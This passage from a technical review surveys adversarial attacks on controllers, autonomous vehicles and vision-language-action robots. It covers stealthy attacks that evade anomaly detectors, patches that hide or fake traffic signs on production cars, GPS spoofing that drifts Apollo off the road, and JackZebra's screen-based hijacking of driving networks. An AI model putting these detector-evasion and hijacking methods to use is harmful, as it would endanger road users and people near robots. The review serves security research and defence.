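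In the other simulation, a car drives at 25 metres per second and keeps its lane using a camera and a heading sensor. The attack began with a shift of one millimetre sideways and 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees) in heading. The heading shift is about a tenth of the heading sensor's noise. It stays constant, but a car that points 0.001 radians off course drifts sideways by 25 × 0.001 = 0.025 metres every second, so the false position reaches a metre after 40 seconds. An unstable balancing robot falls much faster, but the car's error also grows without further tampering with the heading.

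Khazraei and colleagues produced the false images by shifting the real ones a few pixels to the left or right. They suggest that an attacker could instead choose from recorded pictures taken at different positions in the lane. The car left the centre of the road on whichever side the attacker chose. The researchers set two detectors, one chi-squared and one cumulative sum, to a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 runs, both raised alarms as often during the attack as before it.

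An L∞ budget would have ruled out all but the smallest shifts in this attack. Moving a white line sideways by a few pixels changes some pixels from the grey of the road to white, a difference far greater than 24/255. Yet everything in the resulting image could appear in an ordinary image of the road.

The result for the two detectors doesn't show whether a third would have caught the attack. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) notes that, in general, an attack hidden from detectors based on a state observer may be visible to other types. For the car, the claim about all detectors depends on the theory. Khazraei and colleagues compare a value of 0.0106 with a limit of 0.032, but the constants they list multiply to about 0.03, which is only just under the limit.

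### Illusory attacks

Machine-learning researchers have also come to limit attacks by detectability. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, started from the state-adversarial decision process, in which an attacker replaces the state that the policy observes. They added a constraint on what the victim could notice over a whole episode:

minimise the victim's expected reward, subject to D(P‖Q) ≤ ε

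Here P is the probability distribution of everything the victim observes and does in a normal episode, Q is the corresponding distribution under attack, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Khazraei and colleagues swap P and Q in the divergence. In either order, an attack with zero divergence is strictly stealthy, and Franzmeyer and colleagues call it a perfect illusory attack.

An attacker can lie without changing how often the victim observes each state. Suppose that an episode starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time, and that the victim has to choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state makes every choice wrong, but the victim then observes A in two thirds of the episodes, which will eventually look suspicious. A more careful attacker lies whenever the state is A, and half the time when it is B. The victim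 then observes A in a third of the episodes and B in two thirds, as it would without an attack, but chooses wrongly in two thirds of them.

For machines that move, Franzmeyer and colleagues use symmetry to build a perfect attack. If a pole starts out leaning slightly left, the attacker reports an equal lean to the right, which is just as common. The attacker then simulates the machine's physics to compute each new false observation from the previous one and the victim's latest action. The victim balances a simulated pole while the real one receives commands meant for the simulation. This resembles a replay attack, except that the false readings respond to the victim's commands.

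They also used reinforcement learning to train attackers to find harmful attacks with a small divergence. In practice, the training penalised the squared difference between each false observation and the one that the physics predicts from the previous false observation. The attackers also had to stay within a size budget.

### What the detector and the human judges noticed

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the attacks on four standard simulated tasks: a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum, the one-legged Hopper and the running figure HalfCheetah. They scaled the observations by their largest value and allowed the attacker to change each observation by an L2 distance of up to 0.05 or 0.2. The victim had a detector that learned from normal episodes how the machine usually moves. The detector raised an alarm when the cumulative sum of its anomaly scores passed a threshold, set so that about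 3% of normal episodes triggered it.

The results for a budget of 0.2 were:

| Task | Reward without attack | Reward, size limit only | Episodes flagged | Reward, illusory attack | Episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 4% |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 4% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 96% | −261 | 2% |

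The attacks limited only by size did more damage, but the detector flagged nearly all of them. Even when the budget was reduced to 0.05, it flagged between 76% and 100% of the episodes, compared with at most 1.5% for illusory attacks of the same size. So a fairly small change can be easy to detect if it ignores the dynamics.

Because the trained illusory attacks also obeyed the size budget, these figures show the effect of adding a detectability limit to a size limit, and provide little evidence about very large hidden changes. The perfect attacks provide better evidence because their size budget was effectively unlimited. The detector flagged about 3% of them, the same as for normal episodes. They reduced the pendulum's reward to −1,205, lower than the trained attack achieved within its budget. But Hopper still scored 679 points, so an attack that leaves no evidence may do little harm. This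 may be a weakness of the symmetry trick, which was not optimised for damage.

The detector was also at a disadvantage, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the permitted divergence to its sensitivity in each task but did not retrain it to recognise illusory attacks. On HalfCheetah it flagged none of the attacked episodes, although it flags 3% of normal ones. This suggests that the false readings were smoother than real ones, a difference that another detector might pick up.

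Ten graduate students who did not know the study's purpose then watched short videos of the pendulum and the pole on the cart, and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video without an attack. They said it did not for 81% of the videos with the size-bounded attack from the table and 83% of those with a second size-bounded attack, which worked only on the pole. They said the same for 32% of the videos with the illusory attack and 34% of the videos without an attack.

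The difference between 32% and 81% is large enough to be convincing even with ten people. The evidence that people can't detect illusory attacks at all is weaker, because the judges rejected a third of the normal videos, so they were guessing much of the time, and the videos of the pole lasted only ten frames. Someone who knew the machine well and watched it for longer might do better.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also asked whether training and smoothing could replace detection. They report that randomized smoothing improved the victim's performance under attack by an average of 61% at a budget of 0.05 but only 15% at 0.2, while training against a learned attacker improved it by an average of 10% and 8%. The 61% is hard to reconcile with the individual scores. On a scale where 100 is the greatest damage, smoothing reduced the damage from the attack in the table from 85 to 50 at the smaller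 budget and from 87 to 72 at the larger one. With smoothing, however, the damage from the second size-bounded attack rose from 3 to 64 at the smaller budget and stayed at 97 at the larger one. The scores do support the conclusion that smoothing gives little protection against large changes.

### Size and visibility in images

For images, the link between size and visibility is weaker still. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied a standard gradient attack with a budget of 15/255 to images from a driving simulator. The noise was easy to see but did not change the pedestrians' positions in the images. Wang and colleagues had considered 24/255 a good compromise between strength and stealth, but the controllers they attacked used images of only 64 by 64 pixels from games and simple animations. A budget that is acceptable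 in one setting can therefore make an attack obvious in another.

Sun and colleagues argue that defences have looked strong because size-bounded attacks rarely change what an image shows. Some defences restore the true image with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. This works well against added noise, even when the attacker may add a lot of it. Sun and colleagues instead used a diffusion model to attack the controller. One version of the attack removes the pedestrians from a crossing and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. The other shows the controller an imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing. Across several simulated tasks, the attacks reduced the controller's reward by more than half and defeated every defence tested.

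Like a shifted scene, the imaginary journey consists of plausible images of a state that the vehicle isn't in, but its stealth is less certain. Sun and colleagues say that illusory attacks do not scale to images, and they replace the divergence with approximate tests of whether an image looks realistic and follows from the previous ones. Other detectors might still catch an attack that passes these tests. Their attacker also has access to the true state, the policy and all the defences.

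Even researchers who keep the size limit have found that an attack's consistency over time matters. Wang and colleagues attacked controllers that use their memory of earlier frames to predict what will happen. For a simulated walking figure, an attack that Zhang and colleagues had designed to change the action as much as possible in each frame reduced the reward by only 1.8%, because the memory smoothed out the unrelated changes. Adding a single fixed pattern to every frame reduced it by 23.3%. Wang and colleagues' own attack collects harmful patterns in advance, combines 32 of them and gradually changes the mixture. It reduced the reward by 26.1%. A tester who stays within a size limit but attacks each frame separately may therefore badly overestimate a controller's robustness.

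Changes can also be large without affecting an anomaly score. Suppose that a detector for the balancing robot scores each tilt reading by its squared distance from the average of zero. If an attacker reverses the sign of every reading, a lean of 2 degrees to the left is reported as 2 degrees to the right. The reading is wrong by 4 degrees, but its score is the same. The controller then pushes in the direction of the lean, so the tilt grows by a factor of 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 at each step. The growing readings would soon reveal this attack, but it is harder to notice in recorded data that engineers use to design a controller. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) studies such attacks for systems with several sensors, and warns that an analysis based on norms may overlook them and underestimate the threat.

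### Whether an attacker gains by hiding

The evidence so far favours detectability as a description of what an attacker can hide, but an attacker may not want to hide. Some robots have no anomaly detector, and others have no safe response to an alarm. A drone in flight, for example, can't simply switch off its motors. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their victims need a safe fallback and that real ones may not have it. When they compare attacks after allowing for detection, they count the damage as zero in every episode that the detector flags, which in effect assumes that an alarm undoes the whole attack.

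Their rewards show roughly how much damage an attacker gives up by hiding. On HalfCheetah, the size-bounded attack reduced the reward by about 4,240 points and the illusory attack by 2,840, or 67% as much. The illusory attack did 66% as much damage as the size-bounded attack on the pendulum and 71% as much on Hopper. Even if a detector always catches the size-bounded attack and a backup then prevents all further damage, that attack is still the better choice for the attacker when it does more than about 70% of its damage before the backup takes over. Reward is only a rough measure of harm, since one fall may matter more than many lost points.

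On the pole task, an attack loses little by avoiding detection. The victim earns one point for every step until the pole falls too far, so its score shows that the size-bounded attack succeeds after about nine steps and the illusory attack after eleven. The detector flagged every episode of the size-bounded attack, but this does little to keep the pole up, because at the usual 50 steps per second a detector and a backup controller would have less than a fifth of a second to stop the attack.

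If a robot has no detector or responds too slowly, a tester should also allow conspicuous attacks and limit them in some other way, such as by a size budget or by what the sensors can physically register. Most of the conspicuous attacks matter less when the robot can stop safely within a few steps of an alarm. In that case, a size budget may exclude the attacks that matter most, which are large but hard to detect.

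### Control of the data

The attacks in this section also require more access than attacks that use a sticker or a laser. The attacker has to replace the whole image at every step with one that depends on the current state. Khazraei and colleagues concede that physical spoofing may not achieve this, and suggest that the attacker would have to change the camera's firmware or intercept its connection to the controller. They cite cases of people installing custom firmware on Hyundai and Tesla systems. An attacker with that much access might also be able to control the steering commands, and would then not need to falsify images. The shifted scene is therefore a realistic threat mainly when the attacker can alter the camera's data but can't control the actuators.

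The experiments on learned controllers described here all took place in simulation. Physical evidence comes from industrial plants, where attackers falsify numbers instead of images. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes how Erba and colleagues hid attacks from learned detectors in real time on an industrial testbed by changing some of the sensor readings. Their attacks worked against several types of network without access to the one in use. Simple replays worked poorly when the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the monitored values. Zizzo and colleagues studied a water treatment system and found that attackers had to falsify an average of only 2.87 of 12 sensors to hide an attack. These results show that detectors can miss attacks on real equipment, but producing a convincing image for every frame is harder.

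*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* studies an attack that changes when network data arrive without changing their values. A limit on the size of changes to sensor values doesn't restrict such an attack.

Defenders can make attacks harder to hide. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) models stealthy attacks on a nonlinear system as a game between attacker and controller, and designs control signals that reduce the risk from them. In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026), the attacker knows the plant, the controller and the detector's threshold, but the defender has a few secure sensors to expose the deception.

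A secure sensor also brings the two limits closer together, because the detector then determines the size limit and the tester doesn't have to guess it. If the balancing robot has a second tilt sensor that the attacker cannot reach, and the difference between the two readings normally has a standard deviation of about 0.1 degrees, a three-sigma check on that difference limits a hidden error in the first sensor to about 0.3 degrees, however well the attacker imitates the dynamics. If the controller uses only the first sensor, the certificate for bounded errors then limits the lean to 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.42 degrees, apart from noise.

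## Whether fooling one sensor or model endangers the whole vehicle

Most researchers who attack perception models count wrong outputs, such as the share of video frames in which a detector misses a stop sign. System-level tests record whether the vehicle collides, takes a wrong turn or stops for no reason. An attack can cause many wrong outputs without changing what the vehicle does. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a printed patch hid a stop sign from the detector in 71.2% of frames, yet the simulated car stopped at the line in every run.

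If only the vehicle's behaviour matters, many published attacks are harmless, and money spent on resisting them is wasted. People who test components can reply that the rest of the vehicle changes. A tracker that filters out a detector's error today may let it through after a software update, and the same detector may be installed in a car with weaker brakes. So it matters how often an error in one component gets past the others, and whether an attacker can choose the errors that do.

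### Why the car still stopped

Wang, Luo and colleagues printed stop signs with patches from earlier research and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. For each stretch of about 5 metres, they measured how often the detector missed the sign. They then ran a driving simulator that randomly dropped the sign from the detector's output at that rate, while the tracker, planner and controllers worked normally. They tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed, and the simulated car never crossed the stop line.

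The tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next, is the main reason that fooling the detector may not endanger the whole vehicle. With the Apollo software's settings, it starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. If an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames, independently of each other, the chance that any given six frames are all misses is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Another tracker in the tests drops an object only after 40 misses in a row, and the chance of that is about one in a billion. For an attack that hides the sign in 98% of frames, the chances are 89% for the first tracker and 45% for the second.

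An attack must also make the detector miss the sign at the right distance. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the car was tracking the sign before it had to brake. Most of this attack's successes came further away, where they made no difference.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the patches for the distances that matter, from the point where the detector normally first finds the sign to the last point where the car can still stop. They also changed how often the optimiser practises on each size of sign. A sign of width L at distance D appears

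s = f L / D

pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames in which it has a given size is proportional to 1/s², so a car records four times as many frames with a sign about 40 pixels wide as with one about 80 pixels wide. Earlier attacks had practised equally on all sizes.

The redesigned patches raised the share of runs with a violation from zero to about 70% on average. One of them made the car run the stop sign every time at 35 mph, although it hid the sign in only 62.3% of frames overall. The harmless patch, which attacked a different detector, hid the sign in 71.2% of frames.

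In the pedestrian tests, by contrast, a patterned T-shirt from earlier research led to collisions in 47% of runs without any redesign, and a redesigned one raised this to 82%. Component-level attacks are therefore not always harmless. How hard the car brakes also affects the outcome. At 35 mph, a car needs 36 metres to stop if it slows by 3.4 metres per second squared, and about 20 metres if it slows by 6. With Apollo's tracker settings, one of the original stop sign attacks worked in 20% of runs with the gentler braking and in none with the harder braking.

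### Following an error through the vehicle

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers and gives a broader account of what lets an error spread through a vehicle. It represents each attack as an error propagation graph, whose nodes are the attack, the errors it causes inside the vehicle and the physical consequences. Each arrow has a condition that the error must meet to reach the next node.

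Most of the conditions concern three properties. Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error. Continuity is whether the error appears in one frame, in some frames or in practically all of them. Distance is how far from the vehicle the error appears, for example where a false obstacle seems to stand. In simplified form, the conditions are:

| Stage | What the error needs |
|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | the false sensor must outweigh the others |
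| Tracking | errors in several frames that change over time |
| Prediction | errors in practically every frame that change over time |
| Hard braking or collision | an error close to a moving vehicle |

Some stages can also make an error worse. A tracker fills gaps, so if the detector reports a false object in most frames, the planner can receive it in all of them. A predictor extrapolates movement, so it can forecast that an object still some way off will become an obstacle directly ahead.

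Zhang, Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a false vehicle created by lidar spoofing. An attacker could make the victim brake hard by placing the false vehicle right in front of it, but a real car at that range returns many points, and spoofing an object within 5 metres remains difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors. The graph therefore includes a second path, in which the attacker creates a false vehicle further away and keeps it moving over many frames. The tracker follows it, the predictor estimates where it is going, and the planner brakes for a predicted collision a few seconds ahead.

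If the false vehicle is 30 metres ahead in the next lane and the attacker shifts it 10 centimetres towards the victim's lane with each scan, at ten scans a second, it appears to be changing lanes at 1 metre per second. A predictor that looks three seconds ahead will place it 3 metres to the side, in the victim's lane, even though the attacker never created a point near the victim.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues think that existing spoofing equipment can do this. That may be too optimistic for newer lidars, since Sato and colleagues could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. The vehicle's software can also hinder an attack. Apollo smooths the paths of objects before predicting them, and uses its neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. An attack that works when the predictor is tested alone may therefore never reach it in the car.

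The graph works as a checklist and doesn't give the probability that an error gets through. Two experts draw each graph by hand and settle their differences by discussion. Of 15 specialists surveyed, only 53% were satisfied with how it handles uncertainty. The graphs also don't cover cars in which one network turns images directly into driving decisions.

The review's most useful finding may be that, of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization it covers, researchers had tested only four on a system with sensor fusion, which combines several sensors into one estimate. With fusion, a camera may still detect a pedestrian who is missing from the lidar data. The published success rates of the other 55 attacks don't show whether they would work against such a system.

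### Traffic signs and cars on sale

Production cars allow a more direct test. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues drove a car past altered speed limit signs and fooled its built-in sign recognition. But a result from one car is weak evidence about others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published attacks, meant to hide stop signs or 25 mph speed limit signs, on four car models from best-selling brands. Since the cars' software is secret, the team designed each patch on two public detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars.

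Only two of the 30 combinations of patch, car and sign worked, but those two worked in all three runs. Both hid a stop sign from the same car, but no patch hid the speed limit sign from it. Laboratory success rates were a poor guide to these results. One of the two successful attacks had fooled unfamiliar detectors only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, while the attack with the best original figure, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars.

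This is partly because many cars store signs by location. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still treated the sign as present. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it. An attack on such a car therefore needs to work only once to make a false sign appear, but to hide a real sign it has to work at every moment when the car could register it.

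Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The car fooled by two attacks had a memory, and the car without one resisted all six patches the team tried on it.

### Success rates that allow for memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues built this effect into two new measures. Let d be the distance at which the detector normally first finds the sign, v the car's speed and t the time it needs to memorise a sign. The car then has

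m = d / (v t)

chances to do so. If the tester divides the approach into n equal stretches and fᵢ is the attack's success rate per frame in stretch i, then

success in hiding a sign = Π fᵢ^(m/n)

success in making one appear = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

where Π means the product over all stretches. With five chances and a success rate of 80% throughout, the attack hides a sign 33% of the time but makes one appear 99.97% of the time. The usual average would be 80% for both.

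The team recalculated the results of three published hiding attacks, known as RP₂, SIB and FTE, against detectors that the attacker knew fully:

| Attack | Average success per frame | Success allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

These measures are clearly better than the average, but they treat the car's chances as independent. If glare makes a patch effective at 20 metres, it probably helps at 18 metres too, and the attack's true success rate is then higher than the product of the individual rates.

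Speed also makes a large difference. The team drove at 5 mph for safety. If a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs a second to memorise it, it has about 13 chances at that speed but only two at 35 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of succeeding in each second would hide the sign throughout 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 82% at 35 mph. The team's formula therefore suggests that some of the attacks that failed in the car park might work on a road.

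### The 97% result

A year later, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, reported a 97% success rate on two production cars. Their attack uses an image generator to produce a poster that looks like graffiti or a logo to people but that the detector recognises as a traffic sign. The false signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and a warning of children crossing, rather than a stop sign, because one of the cars could not recognise stop signs.

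The team placed the poster in front of the car or off to the side, and drove past ten times in each set-up on a sunny afternoon. Someone in the back seat watched the displays, and a run counted as a success if the false sign appeared on one of them. Between runs, the team drove the car away and made sure its memory was clear, because a sign remembered from the previous run would have counted as a new success.

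The 97% is consistent with the earlier two out of 30 because memory makes it harder to hide signs and easier to invent them, as the two formulas predict. The new posters also transfer better to unfamiliar detectors. However, a symbol on the dashboard is not a driving error. Neither experiment measured whether the car slowed down, and in many cars the driver decides how to respond to a sign.

Ma and colleagues used a simulator to test whether a false stop sign that fools the detector also stops the car. The car stopped for their sign in all ten runs, but never for the signs from three older attacks. The results differed because of range. The detector recognised the new poster from up to 30 metres away, but one of the older ones only from about 15. The formula for false signs doesn't capture this, since it counts a sign that the car first registers at 5 metres as a full success. A measure of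 needless stops would also have to include the braking distance.

### When fusion favours the attacker

Trackers, memory and fusion protect a vehicle by giving weight to its existing estimates. If an attacker can change those estimates, the same weighting makes the error harder to correct. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found such a weakness in Apollo's localization software, which combines satellite positioning, motion sensors and lidar in a Kalman filter.

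One study searched for the most damaging false satellite positions over ten-second periods. On artificial data without noise, even the best attack moved the estimate of the vehicle's position by less than 8 centimetres, because the lidar corrected it five times between satellite readings. On data from a real drive, the error stayed under 0.9 metres, the smallest error that would put a car off a local road, in 76% of the periods. In 14% of them, however, it grew exponentially and passed 2 metres.

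The filter is vulnerable when it is unsure of its position and the lidar reports low confidence. For a single position coordinate, the share of a new reading's error that enters the estimate is

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the filter's own estimate and R that of the reading. Let satellite readings have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If the filter's own is 0.05, K is 0.06, and the outlier test rejects any reading more than about 0.4 metres from the estimate. The attacker can move the estimate by at most 2 centimetres with one reading. If the filter's standard deviation rises to 0.3 metres, K is 0.69 and the test accepts readings up to 0.7 metres away, so one reading can move the estimate by almost half a metre.

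Each false reading the filter accepts lets the next one go further. Eventually the estimate is so far from the truth that the chi-squared test, which is meant to keep out false readings, rejects the correct lidar positions as outliers. The car steers to correct an error that doesn't exist, so if the estimate is a metre too far to the right, it drives a metre to the left.

An attacker can't see how uncertain the filter's estimate is. In Shen and colleagues' attack, the attacker therefore follows the victim in another car, spoofs the victim's satellite receiver cautiously until the victim's car begins to drift, and then increases the false offset exponentially. In two-minute attacks on six recorded drives, using the best settings for each drive, at least 97% of attempts would have taken the car off the road and at least 91.3% into the oncoming lane. When the attacker had to choose the settings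 beforehand, the figures fell to 84.2% and 80.7%.

Shen and colleagues did not attack a car on a road, and they assumed that the attacker could track the victim's position accurately. When they simulated the car's response to the false positions, the success rates changed by less than 4%. The result also shows that average performance is a poor measure of fusion, because the attacker needed only one unsafe ten-second period, even though most periods were safe.

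### Small errors in tracking and prediction

A tracker can enlarge an error in a similar way. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack by Jia and colleagues in which the attacker shifts an object's detected position for a few frames, and the tracker then keeps moving the object along a false path. If each frame shifts the object by 0.3 metres at ten frames a second, it appears to move sideways at 3 metres per second. If the detector then loses the object, a tracker that drops objects after six missed detections would first move it another 1.8 metres.

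Zhang, Luo and colleagues tried three further attacks on recorded driving data. The first changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's past movement, so the predictor had too little history to make a forecast. The second delayed the lidar data by a second, which made a system that fuses lidar and camera data miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The third introduced an error of less than a metre in the autonomous car's own position, which made another vehicle seem about to accelerate towards it.

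In all three attacks, a small error caused a larger one later in the pipeline, without the attacker having to create or remove an object. But the team injected the errors directly into the software and measured their effects only as far as the prediction. Nobody has shown that these attacks would make a planner brake or swerve, or that the next few frames wouldn't correct the errors.

### Steering a car to another destination

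The clearest case of feedback helping an attacker is a system called JackZebra, which Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Crash*. Its purpose is to take a self-driving car to a destination of the attacker's choice without a crash. The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car. Beforehand, the attacker prepares patterns that make the victim's driving network steer by −18, −6, 0, 6 or 18 degrees. A rear-facing camera then observes how the victim responds, and the attacker's computer calculates the correction

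Δφ = −k₁ l − k₂ Δθ

where l is the victim's sideways distance from the attacker's route, Δθ is the difference between its heading and that of the route, and k₁ and k₂ are fixed gains. The screen shows the pattern closest to this correction. This is an ordinary feedback controller, with the victim as its plant.

In simulation, JackZebra hijacked 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving networks. A hijack counted only if the victim came within about 6 metres of the false destination in time. Individual patterns were much less reliable. With one of the networks, only 73.3% of pattern changes steered the victim as the attacker intended. If each junction had depended on a single change, about 39% of hijacks on three-junction routes would have succeeded, but 10 of 13 did, because the attacker could see when a pattern hadn't turned the car far enough and show a stronger one. Scoring each pattern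 on separate images would therefore have underestimated the attack.

A test that counted only crashes would have missed the hijackings. The hijacked cars ran no red lights and braked hard less often than cars driving the same routes normally, though they failed to stop for a full second at two of five stop signs. Counting successful hijacks is a better measure, but it can understate the danger. Adding a filter that smooths suspicious parts of the image cut successful hijacks from 13 of 14 routes to 9, yet in four of the five failures the car had already followed at least 98% of the attacker's route.

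The attack failed in three of 14 combinations of weather and light, two of them with heavy rain. The physical test, which used a model car indoors and a phone as the screen, showed that the patterns could turn the steering left and right, but it did not show that they could divert a car across a city. Both driving networks relied mainly on a camera. A separate program that compared the car's satellite position with the planned route might raise an alarm at the first wrong turn.

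### What closed-loop tests cover and cost

Newer benchmarks measure driving rather than detection, but an attack can succeed on them without causing a collision. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacks networks that propose several paths and choose the one they rate safest. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the attack had a 100% success rate on all four networks tested, while collision rates ranged from 25.8% to 50.7%. An older attack with the same limits and search method lowered the driving scores by about half as much, because it wasn't designed to make the networks choose unsafe paths.

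*AD²* (2026) tests three attacks on two driving systems in a closed-loop simulation. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. A car that stops halfway without an infraction therefore scores the same as one that finishes with a penalty factor of 0.5, perhaps after a collision. When a threat model gives the attacker a specific goal, the tester has to report stops and collisions separately.

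In other benchmarks, the attacker is another road user and does not tamper with any sensor. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) runs every scene twice. The first run records how the tested system drives while other vehicles replay their recorded movements. In the second run, one of those vehicles follows a new path, chosen to be plausible, smooth and likely to cause a collision. This adapts the test to how each system drives, as a real attacker might.

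Limited coverage is the weak point of all such tests. *AD²* uses a single route of 1,130 metres. *RiskStage* (2026), which generates dangerous scenes efficiently, runs its closed-loop test on ten reconstructed scenes. Running many tests on production cars is even harder. Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented theirs and could manage only three runs per combination. At the usual 95% confidence level, an attack that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%. After ten failures the upper limit is 26%, and after 30 it is just under 10%.

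Component tests can cover thousands of images in many kinds of weather for the price of a few such drives. The method of Wang, Luo and colleagues combines the two approaches by measuring the detector's errors on real objects at each distance, then simulating how the car would respond to those errors. The tester can repeat the simulation for other speeds, brakes and trackers without printing another sign. The method works only if the car has a separate detector whose output the simulator can replace. Systems like those that JackZebra hijacked go straight from images to a planned path, so the tester has to generate every image as the car moves, and the result depends on how realistic those images are.

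## How much the attacker should be assumed to know: evidence from robots run by vision-language-action models

Most of the attacks described so far require some knowledge of the target, such as a network's weights or a robot's equations of motion. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* that most work on secure control assumes the attacker knows the plant, the controller, the detector and its alarm threshold. A bound on the damage that holds against this attacker also holds against anyone who knows less, so the operator doesn't have to guess what has leaked.

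Anand and colleagues also call this assumption far from reality. The objection is that it exaggerates the danger and can lead defenders to choose the wrong measures. For example, a covert attacker with perfect knowledge of the plant can do unlimited damage while cancelling every trace of it in the readings, so a worst-case calculation gives the same result for a well-designed system and a poor one. The assumption also hides the value of defences that rely on a secret, such as passing each reading through a secret filter before sending it and reversing the filter at the controller. This defence fails against an attacker who knows everything, but one who doesn't know the filter subtracts the wrong amount and leaves a trace in the residual.

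### Risk when the attacker's model is wrong

A probabilistic risk metric gives the attacker a list of possible plants instead of the true one. In simplified notation, Anand and colleagues write the risk as

R = max over a of ρ over P [ J(P, a) × 1(no alarm) ]

Here P is one of the possible plants, a is the attack, and J(P, a) is the damage the attack would do to P. The last factor is 1 if the attack stays below the alarm threshold on P and 0 otherwise. The risk measure ρ combines the results for all possible plants into one number, such as their average.

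Suppose the attacker of the balancing robot knows only that a lean grows by a factor of 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3 per step, each equally likely, and computes the slowly growing attack for 1.2. If the factor is 1.2, the robot falls without an alarm, which we count as 20 degrees of damage. With either of the other factors, the false readings don't match the robot's motion, and the residual reaches the three-sigma alarm threshold when the robot leans by about 3 degrees. If we count detected attacks as zero damage, the average is a third of 20, or 6.7 degrees.

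The choice of risk measure can affect the result as much as the attacker's knowledge does. If ρ is the worst case, the result is again 20 degrees, as if the attacker knew the factor. Conditional value-at-risk, another common choice, averages only a set fraction of cases, starting from the worst. When that fraction is half, the result is 13.3 degrees.

The formula counts an attack as harmless once it raises an alarm, as does ud din and Ahmed's risk value. This is a weakness because at a lean of 3 degrees, the robot is only about ten steps, or 0.4 seconds, from 20 degrees. Their attack on a car also showed that an attacker who lacks a model of the plant may be able to use recorded traffic instead.

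### Robots that turn pictures and words into movements

Nobody can list the possible plants (the physical systems being controlled) for a robot that has to tidy a kitchen. Many such robots now run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Two well-known ones, OpenVLA and π0, have public weights, and users often fine-tune them, training them further for a particular robot or set of tasks. A typical action is seven numbers that specify how the robot's hand moves and turns and whether its gripper opens or closes.

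Some of these models choose many actions at once. FastWAM, a related model, computes 32 actions from one set of images. If a robot carried out the whole batch at 20 actions a second, one misleading set of images would determine its movements for 1.6 seconds. The next images would show the arm in the wrong place, or a cup it had knocked over, and the model would have to continue from there. The first error can also be large. In one series of simulated attacks, a patch usually turned the direction of movement by 30 to 60 degrees as soon as it appeared. A hand that moves 10 centimetres with a constant error of 45 degrees ends up almost 8 centimetres from where it should be.

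Most of the studies below use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They often report the share of tasks that fail under attack, but the robots also fail some tasks when they are not attacked. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks without an adversarial patch and 39.5% when they put an ordinary picture where the patch would go. The figures below are therefore success rates, with the rate in undisturbed runs for comparison.

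### Gradients, queries and the first frames of a task

Han and colleagues used full access to the models and their gradients to reduce the success rates of OpenVLA and π0-FAST (a variant of π0) to zero.

They then tested an attacker without that access, who could send images and instructions to the model but observed only the actions that came back. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 14%, and π0-FAST's from 85.5% to zero. By default, one patch took 100 rounds of 2,048 queries, or about 205,000. At ten queries a second, this requires almost six hours of uninterrupted access, which a company that offers its model online might notice or prevent. When the attack used a sixteenth of the queries, the robot still completed about half of the tasks in one series.

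In the same experiments, an older attack that could use the gradients of π0-FAST left the model with a success rate of 42%, while the new attack cut it to zero using queries alone. A full-access test with a poor search method can therefore understate the danger more than a query-only test with a better one.

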